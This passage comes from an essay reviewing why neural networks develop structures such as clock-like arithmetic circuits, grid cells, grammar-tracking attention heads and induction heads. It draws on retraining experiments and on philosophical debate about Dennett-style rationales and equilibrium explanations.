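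In a similar case, researchers had concluded that networks multiply modulo p by a much messier method than they use for addition, because the weights seemed to contain every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. If one writes each number as a power of a suitable base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5 with base 2, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which leaves the remainder 2. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents.

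In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider class of operations that includes modular addition and found mixed evidence for universality. Networks learned circuits from the same family, but which ones they learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary.

Yamins and Nayebi review evidence from larger networks that supports the same conclusion. Image classifiers trained from different random seeds usually have similar layers in a similar order. Across several dozen language models, layers at the same relative depth tend to arrange texts in similar ways, though earlier work on such models found that individual neurons can differ even when whole layers look alike. In one study of recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step, harder tasks made the computations more similar across seeds but the weights more different. This result supports the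 contravariance principle for computations but not for weights.

Agreement between networks thus depends on how much detail a description includes. "It uses sines and cosines" covers more networks than "it uses the clock", which covers more than "it uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52". But a description can be too general to explain anything. For example, any network that adds correctly must respond differently to pairs with different sums, whatever circuit it uses.

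### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in rodents and other mammals. Each one fires when the animal is at any point on a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same lattice, shifted but not rotated. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that animals use these cells for path integration, which means keeping track of their position from their own movements. For example, mice get worse at path integration when their grid cells are disrupted.

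The brain's use of hexagons for this is harder to explain. Several teams trained networks on path integration, found grid-like patterns inside them, and took this as an explanation. But the early results varied. Cueva and Wei often found square grids instead of hexagonal ones. Banino and colleagues reported grid cells in a much larger network, but critics said that smoothed random noise looks just as grid-like.

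Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like patterns in several kinds of network, including some trained on tasks unrelated to space, "under a proper setting of training parameters". They took this as evidence that grids are an effective code. The finding also weakens the claim that path integration explains the grids, because a pattern that appears without that task may have little to do with it.

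The best-known dispute concerns work by Sorscher and colleagues, whose networks produced hexagonal grids when trained to report position through simulated place cells. Place cells are neurons that each fire around one location. Real ones respond roughly like a bell curve, strongest at the centre and weaker further away. The simulated cells used a difference of two bell curves, which adds a ring of negative response around the centre.

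That small change matters because any pattern in space is a sum of waves. Suppose the narrow curve has width 1, and one subtracts a curve of width 2 with the same total volume:

| Spatial frequency of the wave | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in a single bell curve | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Strength in the difference | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Slow waves are strongest in the single curve, but the difference peaks near frequency 1. A network that reports position through cells whose responses follow the difference does best by representing waves of about that frequency. Combining such waves while keeping every neuron's activity at or above zero favours a hexagonal pattern. The people who chose the output therefore also chose a preferred spacing for the grid, without meaning to.

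Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) objected that networks trained on path integration develop grids only with particular output encodings and settings. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and others then published two further rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for careful settings refutes the explanation, since the brain might have those settings. They see the output encoding as a more serious problem, because an encoding based on the difference of two curves fits real place cells less well than a single curve does, and many encodings that are more realistic produce no grids.

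Models with the same encoding produce hexagons even without path integration. But their cells fall into two sets rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which researchers don't see in animals. Adding path integration aligns the two sets. So in these models the encoding explains the hexagons, which people most wanted to explain, and the task explains the cells' shared orientation.

In some of the trained networks, the grid cells weren't doing the path integration. Other researchers found that cells responding in parallel bands did most of it, and that the networks could still track position without their grid cells. Finding a structure in a network that performs a task therefore doesn't show that the structure performs the task.

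The review nevertheless finds broad agreement on what produces grid cells. Models need to track movement, encode position precisely and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. The result also depends on whether the measure of a good code is linear, which in effect means that a simple weighted sum of the cells' activity should reveal the position. When neurons are scarce, the best codes are:

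| Measure of a good code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells that each fire at several irregular places | Several modules of grid cells |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington helped develop the nonlinear measure, so they are not neutral judges of it. But Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained several modules when they used that measure with a different kind of recurrent network.

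Some real cells combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction of travel, and they seem to update the brain's estimate of the animal's position. These cells appear in models that researchers wired by hand to do path integration, but not yet in any model optimised for the task. The claim that path integration alone makes grid cells inevitable has failed, but a narrower claim that specifies the measure and the biological limits has fairly good support.

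### What an inevitability claim must specify

Anyone making such a claim has to specify the architecture, because changing the strength of attention was enough to switch a network from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. They also have to specify the whole objective, including any regularization of the weights and the required form of the network's output. Finally, they have to describe the training data. Morwani and colleagues assumed that training covered every pair, and training on only some pairs is a different problem.

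Finally, researchers who claim that a task made a structure inevitable have to state which alternatives they searched. A proof can cover all networks of a given type, but experiments can cover only a sample. If a structure appears in five training runs out of five, it might still be missing from 45 percent of all runs, because a rate that high would produce five successes about one time in twenty. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring the 45 percent down to 5 percent. Even then, runs that differ only in their random seeds don't test other architectures or objectives.

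A defensible claim about induction heads might be that transformers with at least two attention layers, trained to predict text in which pairs of tokens recur often and reliably, develop some head that matches and copies. This claim specifies the architecture, the objective and the data, but to support it, someone would still have to search for other good ways to exploit repetition.

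## Testing a reason by changing the training

If transformers develop induction heads because pairs of tokens recur in their training text, a transformer that gains nothing from such recurrence should not develop them. To test this prediction, researchers have to train another network, because ablating a finished one doesn't change how it was trained. They have begun to do so for induction heads and a few other structures.

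### Egg markings and the cuckoo finch

Naomi Saphra's blog post *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses an example from biology to show what such a test can add. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one bird to the next. European scientists assumed that these markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they work like watermarks. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinias' nests, and a prinia that knows the pattern of its own eggs can tell which egg is the intruder's.

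Saphra sorts evidence by how researchers got it. Observational evidence comes from looking at a trait, correlational evidence from natural variation between individuals, and causal evidence from changing something. Each can concern the finished organism or its development, which gives a grid of six cells. Her account of the eggs fills four of them:

| Evidence | Finished bird | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
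| Observational | The markings look like camouflage | Markings are more elaborate on continents where parasitic birds have a longer history |
| Correlational | The parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings | – |
| Causal | – | Host species that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings |

The islands give the most direct evidence of why the markings exist, because the markings fade there once the proposed reason is gone. A biologist could fill the empty cell for the finished bird by painting over an egg and seeing whether the parent throws it out. If it did, that would show that the markings help now, but they could still have evolved for another reason.

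Islands are an imperfect test because they may also have fewer predators, which would make camouflage matter less there too. Someone who trains networks can come closer to changing one thing while keeping everything else the same.

### Heads that follow grammar

Saphra applied the grid to BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden within a text. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in a single grammatical relation. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". Clark and colleagues observed such heads in 2019, and Voita and colleagues found in the same year that removing them did more damage than removing others. Saphra didn't think this was enough, because the heads could be leftovers that had become so entangled with the rest of the network that it could not function without them.

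Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues looked for better evidence in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They gave each network a parsing score, which measures how often the best head for each grammatical relation attends most to the correct word. They measured grammatical skill with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The network is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

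The first test compared 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The parsing score had no significant correlation with either the loss or grammatical skill. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the heads matter, because the copies' heads may have differed too little for any effect to show.

The history of training was more encouraging. In three new runs, the parsing score shot up about 20,000 steps into training, and the loss fell steeply over the next 10,000 steps. Grammatical skill jumped just after the parsing score levelled off. To date these jumps, the researchers looked for the time t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply, which is where

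[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. If a score is 0.20 at step 15,000, 0.21 at 20,000 and 0.45 at 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, so they weren't an artefact of the scoring.

Heads that appear just before a skill could be what makes the skill possible, or some third change could produce both. To find out, the researchers added a term to the loss:

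L = prediction loss + λ × (the strongest attention between each pair of grammatically linked words, summed over the pairs).

A positive λ penalises the heads and a negative λ rewards them. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | Prediction loss | Grammatical skill | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Heads rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
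| Heads penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Heads penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the penalty was permanent, the parsing score never jumped and grammatical skill stayed low. Rewarding the heads made both jump earlier, but the network's final predictions were much worse.

Training with the penalty allows a comparison that ablation doesn't, because the penalised network had 100,000 steps to learn other uses for its weights. Its loss was still 0.25 nats higher. These heads therefore reduce loss more than whatever training would have built in their place, at least under that penalty.

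Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues accept that something closely associated with the heads may matter, rather than the heads themselves. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help to distinguish these possibilities.

On the islands, biologists watched what happened to a trait after the proposed reason for it disappeared, while in this experiment researchers suppressed the trait and watched what happened to the benefit. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can study training to explain how a mechanism forms, or use it as a tool for answering questions about the model. This experiment mostly does the latter, and it gives unusually good support to the claim that the heads are currently useful. Testing why the heads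 form would require training on text in which grammar doesn't help prediction, such as text with the words of every sentence shuffled.

### Why a brief penalty helped

The networks whose heads the researchers penalised for 3,000 steps and then trained without the penalty had the lowest loss in the table. Their loss was only 0.02 nats lower than that of ordinarily trained networks. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences on the other two measures were not. By 300,000 steps, both kinds of network had a loss of 1.55.

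The advantage may have come from a different strategy. The permanently penalised networks had found a useful one, since their loss dropped early, at about 6,000 steps. It seems to rely on more distant words, because their predictions improved first for long stretches of context and their attention depended less on how near a word was. The grammar heads apparently compete with this strategy, and a short penalty lets it start developing first. After such a penalty, the grammar heads appeared sooner than usual and were stronger.

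If the penalty lasted well beyond the early drop in loss, the jump in the parsing score never happened. Networks did worst when the penalty ended during the drop.

"The heads are there because they reduce loss" survives this result as a claim about current benefit, since a permanent penalty is costly. It does badly as a claim of optimality. Ordinary training was on a slightly worse path than one that began by holding the heads back, and gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. (The penalty ended some 17,000 steps before the heads normally appear, so it can only have suppressed an early tendency towards them.)

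A similar intervention in image classifiers counted more strongly against the single-class neurons mentioned earlier, since performance improved without them. Biderman and colleagues' 2026 position paper cites a follow-up by Ranadive and colleagues (2023), which found that these neurons are remnants of early training. According to Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, the follow-up showed that the network needs the selectivity only briefly, near the start of training. On that evidence, the leftover neurons may also have helped the network reach its later state.

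### Making induction heads easier to build

The first evidence about induction heads also came from timing, since they form just as networks become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings at that point, and some small models behaved the same way when trained on a different dataset.

Olsson and colleagues were cautious about what this shows. They had only about 15 snapshots of training for their large models, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. Networks might also learn at this point to pass information from one layer to another, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Researchers would then credit induction heads with improvements they didn't cause.

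They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match a token against its predecessor without help from an earlier layer. In the modified networks, each head blends the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In "The cat sat", if s is 0.2, then 80 percent of the key at "sat" comes from "cat". A later "cat" can match it directly.

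With this change, one-layer networks learned to make much use of earlier text, which they normally never do. Deeper networks learned to do so earlier than usual. Because the researchers intervened instead of just observing, this is better evidence that matching and copying produces the gain. It also suggests that the need to build the circuit's first head normally delays the second. But Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the gain, and larger models may have other mechanisms. The experiment didn't vary the text, so it doesn't show which text the heads depend on.

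### Changing the data

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, 2022) reports experiments that changed the training data. Networks learned from context when items came in bursts instead of evenly spread, and when there were many rare classes of item. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning varied between contexts.

All of these properties make looking back at the context more useful than memorising. When an item appears in bursts, a recent example is probably nearby. The network has little chance to memorise a rare item, and it can't memorise one whose meaning keeps changing. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, as words are in natural language, a single network could both learn from context and use what it had memorised. Recurrent networks trained on the same kind of data did not learn from context, so the result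 also depended on the architecture.

This is evidence that learning from context depends on the training, but a network could learn from context using a circuit other than an induction head. Reddy (2023) tracked measures of a network's internal activity as it learned to classify items from examples in the context. These measures show which internal changes occur together, but not which of them causes the others. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that the frequency and reliability of recurring token pairs affect the formation of induction heads. This is more direct evidence because it is about the heads themselves.

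### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) developed a way to study causes within the circuit by holding chosen parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control particular neurons with light.

The networks saw two labeled handwritten characters and then had to label a third that matched one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so the networks had to copy the answer from the context. At first they learned only to guess between the two labels in the context, which gives 50 percent accuracy and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After a long plateau, induction heads formed and accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 percent.

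Singh and colleagues identified three components of the circuit that develop smoothly, and they think their interaction produces the sudden change. One component copies the label to the output. Most earlier work treated copying as the easy part and concentrated on how the head finds the right token.

A simplified calculation shows how smooth growth can look sudden. Suppose the strength of copying is a = uvw, where u, v and w are the strengths of the three components, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit of a. The slope for each component is then the product of the other two, so each grows slowly while the others are weak. If all three start at 0.1, the time they take to reach full strength is:

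| Strength of each growing component | Time with all three growing | Time with one held at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 9.0 | 2.3 |

When all three grow, copying reaches only 0.5³, or an eighth, of its final strength after eight of the nine units of time. The remaining seven-eighths comes in the last unit. Someone who searched only the training text from that last unit for the cause of the sudden rise would miss most of the cause.

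The researchers also asked why their networks had so many induction heads. In the finished network, removing any head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. They then trained new networks with only one second-layer head switched on. Whichever head they chose learned the task, though later than the full network did. So repetition in the data explains why the network has an induction head, but no particular head was necessary. The extra heads made learning faster, and they probably exist because each could still reduce the error while the others were unfinished.

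### Induction heads that fade or change jobs

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough. Biderman and colleagues connect this with later evidence that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

The simplified copying head from earlier suggests how this could happen. As memorised associations raise the probability of the copied token, the slope for copying approaches zero. Weight decay can then gradually remove the head, which would be a leftover in the meantime. This may never happen completely on ordinary text, because new names and phrases keep appearing. It had not happened by the end of training in Olsson and colleagues' small networks without MLPs.

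The definition of "in-context learning" makes a large difference. Olsson and colleagues measure it as how much better a network predicts the 500th token than the 50th, but most researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the network has to continue. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

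They also compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Researchers find function-vector heads by averaging a head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, and then inserting this average while the network reads examples with shuffled answers. If the network becomes more likely to give the right antonym, the head carried information about the task.

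Few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more except in the smaller models, although the difference shrank as models grew.

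This narrows the claim about how induction heads currently help the network. They reduce loss on text that repeats itself, but in larger models they are not what lets the network learn a task from examples.

Induction heads may still have helped that ability develop. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads did not behave like induction heads at any checkpoint. The heads that seem to change might instead perform several functions at once, with induction becoming a smaller part of what they do, though this makes it hard to explain why function-vector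 heads with little sign of induction matter so much.

Yin and Steinhardt only observed these changes, but they suggest removing induction heads during training to see what happens to the function-vector heads. If the conjecture is right, function-vector heads should form late or not at all. That result would not affect the claim that induction heads exist because they reduce loss on repeated text, since gradient descent could not have built them to support heads that didn't yet exist.

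### Deleting and duplicating influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan traced induction heads to repetitive training samples such as XML and LaTeX. An influence score only estimates a sample's effect, so they checked the result by retraining. They used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and focused on the part of training when the heads form. In some runs they ignored the updates from the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, and in others they repeated those samples.

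Ignoring the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had hardly any effect. This strongly supports a claim about training history, because it confirms that these samples were helping the heads form at the time.

However, the heads did not depend on the influential samples to form, since they eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had ignored those samples or repeated them. Without the samples, other text could still produce the heads, but more slowly. Chen, Luo and Pan call the formation of the heads a collective property of the training text.

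Their other results fit the idea that a circuit's components grow gradually for a long time before their combined effect shows. Influential samples were spread evenly through training rather than clustered around the sudden rise in the heads' scores. When the researchers replaced the influential samples from one stage with those from an earlier or later stage, the replacements also worked better than random text.

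In these experiments, the gain from earlier text rose and fell with the heads, which is further evidence that the heads produce it. But repetitive text may also teach a network other ways of using context, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

They also tried to isolate the property that makes the samples effective. They had a language model describe the patterns in the influential text and write programs to generate more text with those patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16 percent across the four models. The generated text kept the originals' structure but little of their content, so the structure is probably what makes the samples effective. However, natural samples worked better in large quantities, perhaps because the artificial ones were too similar to each other.

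### Taking away the reward for predicting repetitions

The closest equivalent to an island without cuckoo finches is an experiment in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026). Wang and Murfet work backwards from a desired structure to the training data that would produce it, using "susceptibilities", which describe how a part of the network would respond if training gave slightly more weight to a particular piece of text. The response reflects how far that part's weights can vary before the loss rises much.

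An invented example with two parts and two kinds of text shows how this works:

| | Response to more weight on text A | Response to more weight on text B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Part 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose we want to change part 1 by one unit and leave part 2 alone. If a and b are the changes in the weights of texts A and B, they must satisfy 3a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0. The solution is a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, so we give more weight to text A and less to text B. A real network is trained on far more pieces of text than it has parts, so there are many solutions, and Wang and Murfet choose the one that changes the data least.

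They tried this on a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. Their measurements linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue an earlier repetition. In an abstract about mice, for instance, rare biological terms stood out only from their second appearance on. The researchers then trained new models in which errors on such tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each setting.

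Hardly any induction heads formed when the weight was zero. With double or quadruple weight, they formed earlier and became stronger. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with quadruple weight often had three.

A weight of zero removes a token's contribution to the loss but leaves the token in the text. The models were therefore still trained on text with plenty of repetition, but predicting it did not reduce their loss. Earlier evidence left open the possibility that something else about repetitive text produces induction heads. This experiment makes that much less likely and supports the claim that the heads depend on the reduction in loss itself.

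The heads that record the previous token also developed less when training didn't reward predicting repetitions. So at least in this model, the benefit of copying seems to explain much of the development of the first head in the circuit as well as the second.

Deleting a tenth of the samples only delays induction heads, which fits with the idea that one source of repetition can replace another. If XML is removed, for example, LaTeX can still provide repetition, but nothing can replace all repetition at once. A researcher who removes one source of a benefit may therefore wrongly conclude that the benefit doesn't matter.

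One weakness is that Wang and Murfet chose the tokens by measuring which ones the heads were sensitive to, and the pattern they used also contrasts repetitions with word endings. The claim is therefore about something slightly more complicated than "repeated pairs of tokens". The result would be easier to interpret if the tokens were selected by a simple rule about repetition, without measurements from the network.

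### Two rules that reduce the loss equally

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet changed which solution networks learned in a case where a reduction in loss could not explain the outcome. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket.

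The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because a network that counts will accept them and one that checks nesting will reject them. Networks trained on the original data rejected 31 percent of these strings on average. Most of the networks counted and some checked nesting.

Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, Wang and Murfet looked at how tightly each one constrains the weights. Their measure, λ, describes how fast the range of suitable weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If halving the permitted excess loss leaves half of the suitable settings, λ is 1, and if it leaves a quarter, λ is 2. In an idealised theory of learning from n examples, the odds in favour of the less constrained of two equally accurate solutions are roughly

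n^(difference in λ) to 1.

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1.

They then added strings that would change λ more for one rule than for the other. Both rules gave the right answer on every added string. One set consisted of correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(()())))". As predicted, these strings made the nesting rule more constrained and hardly affected the counting rule. All 100 new networks trained on the enlarged data learned to count, and they rejected only 0.4 percent of the omitted strings.

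The researchers used another set of strings to try to make the counting rule more constrained. The average rejection rate among 100 networks rose to about 50 percent, so more of them learned to check nesting, as the researchers had hoped. But the strings had made both rules less constrained, with a much larger effect on the nesting rule. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the theory behind it was right. If nobody had measured how constrained the rules were, the correct prediction about the outcome would have hidden the mistake.

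Either rule reduces loss on these strings, so that reason can't explain why a network learned one instead of the other. The explanation has to include how easily training can find each solution. It also depends on the assumption that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the idealised theory favours, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

### What retraining can't isolate

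Removing one kind of text from the training data always changes something else too. Taking out XML and LaTeX, for example, also takes out a good deal of code and mathematics, and a circuit might fail to form because of that loss. Removing an equal amount of random text controls for the quantity of training but not for its content. Changing the weight of individual tokens in the loss is more precise, but it still alters the gradients for every part of the network, including the parts the circuit uses.

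Biderman and colleagues also point out that examples seen later in training have more influence on the final model, which complicates the question of which text built a circuit. Researchers can ask how much an example would matter on average if they reshuffled the data and trained again, or how much it affected a particular model, given the actual order of training. An XML file might matter little by the first standard and a great deal by the second. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

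The other obstacle is the amount of compute that retraining takes. Chen, Luo and Pan traced influential text for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but fully retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute. The bracket experiment needed 100 networks for each dataset, which is feasible only because the networks are tiny. Results from small models may not apply to larger ones, since induction heads matter less for few-shot learning in larger models.

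There is some evidence that small models can stand in for slightly larger ones. Artificial text based on samples that influenced a 14-million-weight model raised a 160-million-weight model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521. But this range of sizes is very small compared with the gap between these models and the largest language models.

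Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict what training will produce before they run it. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. To make a comparable prediction about a circuit, a researcher would state, before anyone trained the large model, what text the circuit depends on and roughly when it should appear. Developers train large models anyway, so testing such a prediction would require checkpoints but no second training run.

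## Whether the reason explains or only redescribes

Suppose a network has an induction head because copying lowered the loss on repeated text, and suppose someone saved every change to every weight during training. For a model with 3 million weights trained for 50,000 steps, the record would list 150 billion changes. It would include everything that happened to the weights, so it isn't obvious what the reason could add.

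### The redundancy argument

One can argue that it adds nothing:

1. The updates to the weights produced the circuit.
2. The reason was not a further event that acted on the weights alongside the updates.
3. Something helps to explain a circuit only if it did some of the work of producing it.
4. So once we have the updates, the reason explains nothing further.

In *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”*, Benzon (2015) discusses the plover's broken-wing display and calls free-floating rationales redundant. Benzon argues that once a biologist has spotted the pattern in how the animals behave and evolve, adding a rationale doesn't make anything more predictable.

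But Benzon also distinguishes predicting from explaining. Astronomers could predict the motions of the planets before Newton derived them from physical laws. Likewise, one can predict that a mother bird will act wounded without being able to explain why. Benzon thinks the explanation requires the evolutionary costs and benefits of what the animals might do. One of those benefits is that the display fools predators, which is what Dennett calls the rationale. Benzon's explanation therefore still includes the reason, even without Dennett's term for it.

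The numbered argument goes further, since it would exclude the benefit too. Its first two premises seem true. For the simplified copying head, the reason is that the copied token came next 30 percent of the time while the network gave it a probability of only 10 percent. This fact had no effect on the weight beyond the gradient's, because the average gradient is the difference between those two figures.

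The third premise is the weak one. If a 12-tonne lorry breaks a bridge that can bear 10 tonnes, the fact that the lorry was over the limit explains the collapse, even though being over the limit is not a force in addition to the lorry's weight.

### A thinner stance

The philosopher Christopher von Bülow has a milder objection in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014). He accepts that there are reasons in nature, but thinks that Dennett needlessly takes the intentional stance towards natural selection, as when he says that Mother Nature "recognizes" a rationale. Von Bülow replies that beliefs are useful in explanations because they can be false, as when a driver mistakes the clutch for the brake. Over many generations, selection almost never favours a trait that doesn't help. So we can explain why selection favoured a trait by saying that the trait was better, and never need to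 add that selection "thought" so.

He also thinks the design stance supports inferences that don't hold for natural selection. An archaeologist who finds a hammer head can infer the shape of the missing handle, because the parts of a designed object fit together. Nobody can infer one part of natural selection from another in this way, because neither an engineer nor evolution designed it.

Von Bülow proposes a "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps favouring some quality and whatever promotes it. In natural selection the quality is reproductive success, and in training it would be low loss. From this stance one can predict that a trained network will have low loss, but not that it will contain an induction head. Predicting the induction head requires knowing that copying helps on repeated text. Von Bülow accepts that working out what is good for what requires the design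 stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, but he would apply them to the organisms, not to selection.

His argument about beliefs applies fairly well to gradient descent. A minibatch can move a weight the wrong way, but these errors tend to average out. Some persist, as in the ResNet whose last layer raised the loss over training as a whole. Researchers could trace much of that error to momentum, and adding that gradient descent had a false belief wouldn't improve the explanation. His argument about design applies less well, because engineers designed gradient descent and choose its step size, momentum and weight decay to suit one another.

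Both arguments are compatible with the reason being real. Von Bülow thinks a rationale can be real even if nobody has ever appreciated it, as long as some possible agent could notice the pattern and use it.

### What the record of updates leaves out

In his 1990 paper, Dennett answers the objection that reasons are redundant. He grants that we could describe natural selection without mentioning reasons, but argues that the description would be cumbersome and lack generality. We would also miss "the pattern that permits prediction and supports counterfactuals" (claims about what would have happened in other circumstances).

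The 150 billion changes illustrate his point. They all come from one training run, so they don't show whether an induction head would also have formed with a different random seed or with text that had no repetition. Someone who also had the training program could run it again and get a second enormous list, but to compare the two they would have to know what to look for, such as heads that continue repeated sequences.

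The philosopher Jonathan Bennett has a test, the unity condition, for whether a purpose is worth adding to a mechanical explanation. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) imagines an animal that brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A simple trigger explains every case, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to many different cues, and all these episodes have in common is that the behaviour tends to bring it food. No physiological explanation would pick out just those episodes, so the purpose adds something even though physiology could explain each episode more precisely.

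Bennett writes about beliefs and desires, but his test also works for claims about loss reduction. A single induction head resembles the animal with tentacles. Matching and copying account for what it does on repeated text, and adding that this lowers the loss doesn't group any new cases together.

The test gives a different result when applied to many networks trained on many texts. Induction heads form in training on XML, LaTeX, database rows and other texts where copying lowers the loss. The heads sit in different places and have different weights, but they all copy. The claim about loss connects the texts to the heads, which no list of weight changes does. It therefore explains well why networks keep developing such heads, though it is a poor explanation of what one head does.

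In his 1993 reply, Dennett doubted that the test could distinguish genuine purposes, because one theorist can dismiss another's unifying concept as shorthand for a list of separate triggers. That objection is fair if the list is complete, but we can also use a purpose to predict cases that aren't on the list yet. Bennett thinks we can predict that the second animal will dig for food even if nobody has seen it dig, as long as we have grounds for thinking it isn't a coincidence that all its abilities bring it food. He thinks evolution or learning can provide those grounds. Training provides similar grounds for networks, so we can use the reason to predict that a transformer trained on a new kind of repetitive text, such as songs in musical notation, will learn to copy there too.

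### Many histories with one outcome

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used that term for an explanation that leaves out how something came about and instead shows that many different histories would have led to the same outcome.

His main example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females, which Rice (2013) describes in detail in *Moving Beyond Causes*. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, which together produce 160 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average eight offspring and females two. Parents who have sons therefore tend to have more grandchildren, and the tendency to have sons spreads until the numbers are equal. If males were more common, the same reasoning would favour daughters. The explanation doesn't require knowing which sex used to be more common or how the ratio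 changed.

Fisher also didn't need to know the genetics. Sober points out in a textbook that Fisher had no evidence of genes for sex ratio. Finding such genes would be relevant to the explanation, but the explanation doesn't seem to require them.

The simplified induction circuit also has an equilibrium. As before, u is how strongly the first head records the previous token, v is how strongly the second head uses that record, and a = uv is the strength of copying. Suppose the copied token is right 30 percent of the time and would have a probability of 10 percent without copying. Training stops changing a when copying has raised that probability to 30 percent, which happens at

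a = ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.35.

With very small steps and no weight decay, four different starting points lead to these results:

| Starting u | Starting v | Final u | Final v | Final strength of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.10 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.16 | −1.17 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

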